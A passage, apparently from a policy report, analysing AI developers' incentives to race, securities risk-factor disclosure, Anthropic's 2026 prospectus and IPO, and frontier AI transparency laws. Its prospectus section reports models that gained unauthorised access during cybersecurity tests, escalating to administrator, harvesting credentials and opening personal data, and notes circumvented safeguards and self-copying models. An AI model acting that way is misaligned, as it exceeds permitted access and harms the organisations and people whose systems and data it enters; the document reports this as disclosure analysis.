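Choi and colleagues find that, for a given advantage of being first, companies race when the technology's risk is low and start to wait for each other as the risk rises. At very high risk, no company launches early, with or without competition. The public may still need protection at any of these levels, because companies do not bear all the harm.

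They also find that a company without competitors would launch at the best time for society only if the ratio of harm to others to the company's liability equaled the ratio of customers' benefit to its profit. Suppose a safe product earns the company 10 and gives its customers benefits worth another 20, while an accident costs the company 30. If the accident also did 60 in harm to others, society's gains and losses would both be three times the company's, and the company would launch when it was best for society. If the harm to others were 300 instead, the company would launch far too readily. A frontier developer that could cause a disaster larger than its own value has this same incentive to launch too readily, even without competitors.

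Competition in frontier AI seems closer to a race to launch first than to a waiting game. Choi and colleagues list several advantages of launching first. Customers' use of a model produces data for improving it, and people who have set up an AI agent to suit their habits find it hard to switch. Developers also use similar methods, which strengthens the incentive to race. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm, which would not be true of an AI model that had copied itself to other computers.

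### Why companies race towards something they fear

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which companies competing to build AI that matches people at most mental work divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, as more companies compete, each spends a larger share on speed and a disaster becomes more likely.

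Companies may keep racing even if they expect a net loss. Suppose a company would lose 100 in a disaster, whether or not it joined the race. The chance of disaster is 20% if it stays out and 21% if it joins, but joining also gives it a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 50. If it stays out, it loses 20 on average. If it joins, it loses 21 on average from disaster but gains 12.5 from the prize, so it joins because its net loss is only 8.5. Its chief executive could then sincerely warn that the race is a mistake and ask for rules that would slow everyone down, while still spending billions on the race.

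In this model, a company can slow its competitors by committing to caution, provided they believe it. Choi and colleagues' examples suggest this would work if companies race only because they fear missing out, since a believable promise to wait removes the reason to hurry. But if launching first is the better choice whatever the competitor does, as in the table, a promise to wait lets the competitor earn 6.4.

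The promises OpenAI and Anthropic have made are weak commitments. Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies once the company loses its lead, so a competitor can end the delay by catching up. Binding rules for all developers would not have this weakness, so companies have an honest reason to ask for regulation as well as the self-interested ones that David Sacks suspected.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that limiting computing power can backfire in a market with few companies, because companies with more resources can devote some to safety as well as speed. The researchers see more promise in having fewer competitors and supporting them, or in a publicly funded project that puts safety first. But fewer competitors would leave the public with fewer independent sources of information about the technology.

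A laboratory with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster without releasing it, and METR's findings suggest that this advantage is growing. A company under pressure may therefore use a new model for its own research immediately and release it late or never. Anthropic used Model 2 internally without releasing it, though Mowshowitz suggests that the model may also have been too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Holding a model back does not slow the race if the company is already using it to build a successor, even though the decision looks like caution from outside.

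## What the law makes companies disclose

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page when the company decided that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic disclosed this in a share prospectus, which the law required it to file. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of a voluntary report risks some of its credibility, but if it leaves the fact out of a prospectus, it may have to compensate the people who bought its shares.

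### How the risk-factor rules work

A company must describe its material risks when it sells shares to the American public. All but the smaller listed companies must describe them again in their annual reports and mention material changes in their quarterly reports. Since 2020 the SEC has told companies to put risks that any business faces at the end of the risk section, under a separate heading, and to add a short summary if the section runs to more than 15 pages.

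People who buy shares can sue if the sale documents contain a false statement or leave out a fact that the rules required. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. It is harder to sue over annual reports. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over an omission only if it made something else the company said misleading.

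Suppose Aldwick is selling shares and has to decide whether to disclose the deleted backups. Disclosing the fault would cost it $30 million in lower proceeds and lost orders. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the fault comes out after the sale, and buyers would then win $150 million in damages. Silence would therefore cost Aldwick $45 million on average, which is $15 million more than disclosure.

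But Aldwick could also write that its products "may take unintended actions that result in loss of data". That sentence would alarm few buyers and might cost $2 million. If it also persuaded courts to reject two-thirds of claims, expected damages would fall to $15 million. The total would then be $17 million, less than the cost of either silence or a full description. A rule that punishes silence can therefore lead companies to fill their filings with boilerplate.

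Courts and regulators can change the result by refusing to accept "may" as a warning about something that has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors others might misuse its users' data when it knew that a developer already had. A federal appeals court later let shareholders sue over similar wording. If Aldwick's vague sentence gave it no protection, the total cost would be $47 million, and the full description would again be cheapest.

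Long lists of risks also offer companies legal protection. A 1995 law shields a company whose forecasts turn out wrong if it gave meaningful warnings about what could make them wrong. The law excludes initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle to those. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, and lawyers cannot know which one a judge will look for years later.

### What investors learn from risk factors

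In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested whether the risk factor section of annual reports gives investors more than boilerplate. They counted words associated with financial, legal, tax and other risks in reports from the first years after the SEC made the section compulsory in 2005. Companies that faced greater risk wrote more about it, and companies exposed to one type of risk devoted more of the section to that type.

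The researchers then estimated how much investors would have expected each company to write. The estimate accounted for about 80% of the differences between filings, and the rest could have been news to investors. Share prices did worse around the filing date when a company wrote more about risk than expected. Further tests suggested that investors were reacting to greater risk rather than lower expected profits.

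*The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had lower returns around the filing date than companies that did not. A company has to update its risk factors only if something material has changed, so the update itself gives investors new information.

These results do not rule out boilerplate. If a company devotes five pages to lawsuits in language copied from a competitor, an investor still learns that the company worries about lawsuits. But counting words cannot show whether the investor also learned which lawsuits the company faced or how likely it was to lose them.

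*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* examines the wording of companies' AI risk disclosures as well as the amount. The researchers searched more than 30,000 annual reports for 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". In a random sample of 385 matches, only two had nothing to do with AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. The paper suggests that the SEC's warnings against "AI-washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI, may have made companies more willing to call AI a risk than a strength. Lawyers may also have added a paragraph on AI risk because other companies had one.

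In 2024, companies wrote an average of 2.7 sentences on AI risk. The researchers closely read the AI passages of 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms, and found an average of 11 sentences on legal risk, eight on competition and five on harms to society. The big technology firms tended to attribute harms to society to other people's misuse of AI rather than to flaws in their own systems. Meta's warning to investors that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products" would be true of almost any company.

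None of the 50 companies, which included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities. Alphabet's subsidiary Google had published a safety framework about such capabilities in May 2024. Google evidently considered them serious enough to test for, but Alphabet's lawyers may have thought them too remote to matter to shareholders. The researchers judged the language by reading it and did not measure how generic it was, so they could not say whether companies are vaguer about AI than about other risks.

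### Anthropic's 69,800 words

Anthropic's prospectus was a harder case for lawyers because its executives had talked about human extinction for years. Before the filing, a writer for The State of AI observed that this had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". A prospectus is different because officers and directors have to sign it. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a business journalist wondered how the lawyers would turn "we might cause the end of civilization" into a risk factor.

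In its SEC filing, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about sufficiently advanced AI. Without appropriate safeguards, it wrote, such systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or let them act with great autonomy.

The sentence does not state how likely the danger is or whether Anthropic's managers share the concern. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A shareholder who sued after a lesser disaster could not complain that Anthropic had not mentioned the subject, but a reader who knew only the company's sentence would not guess that Amodei's estimate was so high.

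Other warnings are more concrete. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", avoiding Facebook's mistake by telling investors that the event had already happened. It warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

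Mills compares the 69,800 words of risk factors with 50,400 in the prospectus of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum's section is also long and few people expect quantum computers to threaten human survival. Prospectuses may also have grown longer in general since Meta went public in 2012.

Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. These admissions lend some support to Jacob Coxon's fear that competition would lead the company to cut corners.

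### How the warning changed in two weeks

Under Anthropic's safety policy, an observed or expected doubling of progress meets the threshold if AI plays a substantial part in it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. A single model could also meet the threshold if it became able to replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer.

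In the first version of its prospectus, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for such an acceleration. It also told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the same amendment, Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible (杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). On 10 November it removed the statement about current models and said that it had met the threshold.

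One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card describes one model and the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go.

The timing suggests that legal liability and outside checks can reinforce each other. On 5 November METR had published its view that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July. If Anthropic had still described crossing it as a future event, a shareholder's lawyer could later have quoted METR's review against the company. But Anthropic did not explain the change, and its own data alone may have prompted it.

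Investors still received a conclusion without the evidence for it. The amendment does not state which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not publish them. Investors had to trust Anthropic's judgement on a threshold it had defined itself.

The policy describes what Anthropic plans to do when it meets the threshold, but lists more demanding measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An investor worried about the cost of safety could find that reassuring, because Anthropic has not committed to taking the most expensive precautions while its competitors avoid them.

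### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, accepts that the prospectus mentions catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents, but objects that each appears only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He compared the prospectus with a 103-entry register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills because of it. The register includes a doctor in Poland whose skills declined and someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged.

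As far as the register shows, Anthropic's products did not harm those two people, so the company had no obvious reason to tell investors about them. But the complaint fits Allmendinger and colleagues' finding that companies' filings rarely cover harms to society at large. If patients lose $34 million and cannot sue, the loss may not be material to investors, in which case a company can legally leave it out.

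Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how its products harm other people. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but he finds that the company describes its efforts rather than the results. He has an interest in the proposal because his register would supply much of the material for the statement. Anthropic's competitors would have no such duty unless they had the same legal form, so a law that covered all the companies would be fairer.

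Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, in what it told investors, mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and understated its willingness to pay for safety. The 61-word sentence supports his first point. His last point matters more to a shareholder, because a promise to sacrifice profit for safety is a risk to someone who buys the shares for profit.

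Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Because Amodei had spoken about extinction so often, Anthropic could hardly leave it out of the prospectus. A company whose executives had never mentioned extinction could omit it with less fear of a lawsuit, because nobody could quote them. The threat of liability may encourage full disclosure in the prospectus while discouraging executives from speaking frankly in the years before. According to Semafor, OpenAI's lawyers were preparing its offering documents in September. They will face much the same problem because of Altman's past warnings.

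### The share sale

On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). By the time trading began two days later, it had increased the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press called the sale the biggest ever in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It raised about $81 billion, a quarter more than the earlier plan would have raised at $78 a share, and the shares closed up 17% on the first day.

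The sale shows that a company can warn of human extinction and still attract investors. It is weak evidence that investors do not mind such warnings, since Anthropic was also growing fast. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure a year earlier (AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). Nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched with milder risk factors. Most buyers had also heard the warnings before, and in Campbell and colleagues' study investors reacted to what they had not expected.

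An investor who thinks only about money should also worry less about extinction than about an equally likely lawsuit that would bankrupt Anthropic. Suppose a buyer can put $83 into one Anthropic share or into government bonds. If AI killed everyone, both would be worthless, so a 10% chance of extinction gives the buyer no reason to prefer the bonds. A 10% chance that a lawsuit bankrupts Anthropic would reduce the value of the share to about $75 and leave the bonds unaffected. The success of the sale is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to a warning of losses that only the company and its shareholders would suffer.

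Some warnings may have raised the price of the shares. Nine days before trading began, investors learned about a threshold for dangerous acceleration, which they could read as a hazard or as a sign that Anthropic was improving its products quickly and would grow.

The later share price is inconclusive. It fell below $83 within a week and was about 45% above that price by 4 December, according to *Fortune*. Buyers also had to consider the company's $895.4 billion in commitments to spend on computing and infrastructure. They accepted limited power over the company, since its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust can elect most of the directors. This arrangement gives managers some protection if shareholders object to their warnings, although a low share price would still make it harder to raise money and pay staff.

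### Laws written for frontier developers

Securities law protects investors, so governments that want information about danger to the public have begun to write separate rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, argued for such rules. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish information to a clear standard, outsiders would be free to test their claims, and officials would collect reports of harm.

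Three months later California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores had sponsored. In the European Union, a code of practice describes how companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

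| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | Published in July 2025; regulators have been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Largely the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
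| What officials receive | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Similar risk summaries | The full framework, and a report before each model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

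The main duties in California's act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. The act would have changed some of the behaviour that outsiders complained about in 2025. A large developer must now publish its safety report by the time it releases a new frontier model, rather than weeks later. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. But the act does not require any outside evaluation, so it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims, whereas Bommasani and colleagues' approach calls for both.

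Each developer also writes its own safety framework. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, so the promises are more than publicity. The possible fine also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest, much as liability gives them a reason to write vague risk factors. The fine may be too small to have much effect either way. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. By comparison, 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion.

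The rules are least specific about models that companies use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use and that the EU code asks for a description of how a developer uses a model in its own work. Neither specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose. A company could comply by stating that its researchers use a model for coding and that it considers the risk low.

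Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose a list of facts instead: how long their internal models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to make a model deceive its monitors, and what share of internal computing goes to these models. They accept that publishing the last figure could make competitors hurry, because a sudden shift towards internal use would suggest that a company had started to automate its research. They therefore propose that developers publish only a rough summary and give the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence.

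### What developers may keep secret

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This definition covers most of what a company would hide because of Verrecchia's proprietary cost. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment would probably qualify.

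Securities law bars companies from redacting contract terms that are material to investors, but SB 53 lets a developer redact a trade secret even when it is important to public safety. Investors therefore have a stronger claim to information about risks to a company's value than California residents have to information about catastrophic risks.

The act requires a developer that redacts information to describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and to keep the original text for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, as they did with METR's assessment, and an investigator could later demand the original. New York's act also lets developers redact trade secrets.

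Under the European code, developers give officials the detailed documents in confidence and can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summaries. This resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model. The arrangement works only if officials have the staff to understand what they receive. Customers and independent researchers have to rely on those officials' judgement.

### Penalties for saying too much

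Governments also punish companies for false statements they make voluntarily. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its system removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to help with most orders. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

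In each case investigators could compare the claim with what the product did at the time. It would be much harder to prove that a company had exaggerated a future danger. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they overstate the risk or understate it. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It would therefore be hard to punish a company for sincerely forecasting either that AI might kill everyone or that it will not.

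Claims about existing safeguards are easier to check. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC had not charged either company by early December.

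The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. If Aldwick advertised that its agent never deletes backups, the 3 failures in 2,000 runs would make the claim deceptive. If it advertised only that it "takes safety seriously", investigators would have little to compare with the test results. Such enforcement discourages false reassurance, but it can also lead honest companies to replace exact figures with slogans. Rules that specify what a company must report counter that tendency because a slogan does not satisfy them.

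The FTC can also demand internal emails and test results that no disclosure law requires a company to publish. Records like these showed what Theranos's managers knew when they spoke to investors. If the FTC brings a case against a frontier developer, some of the developer's internal records may become public.
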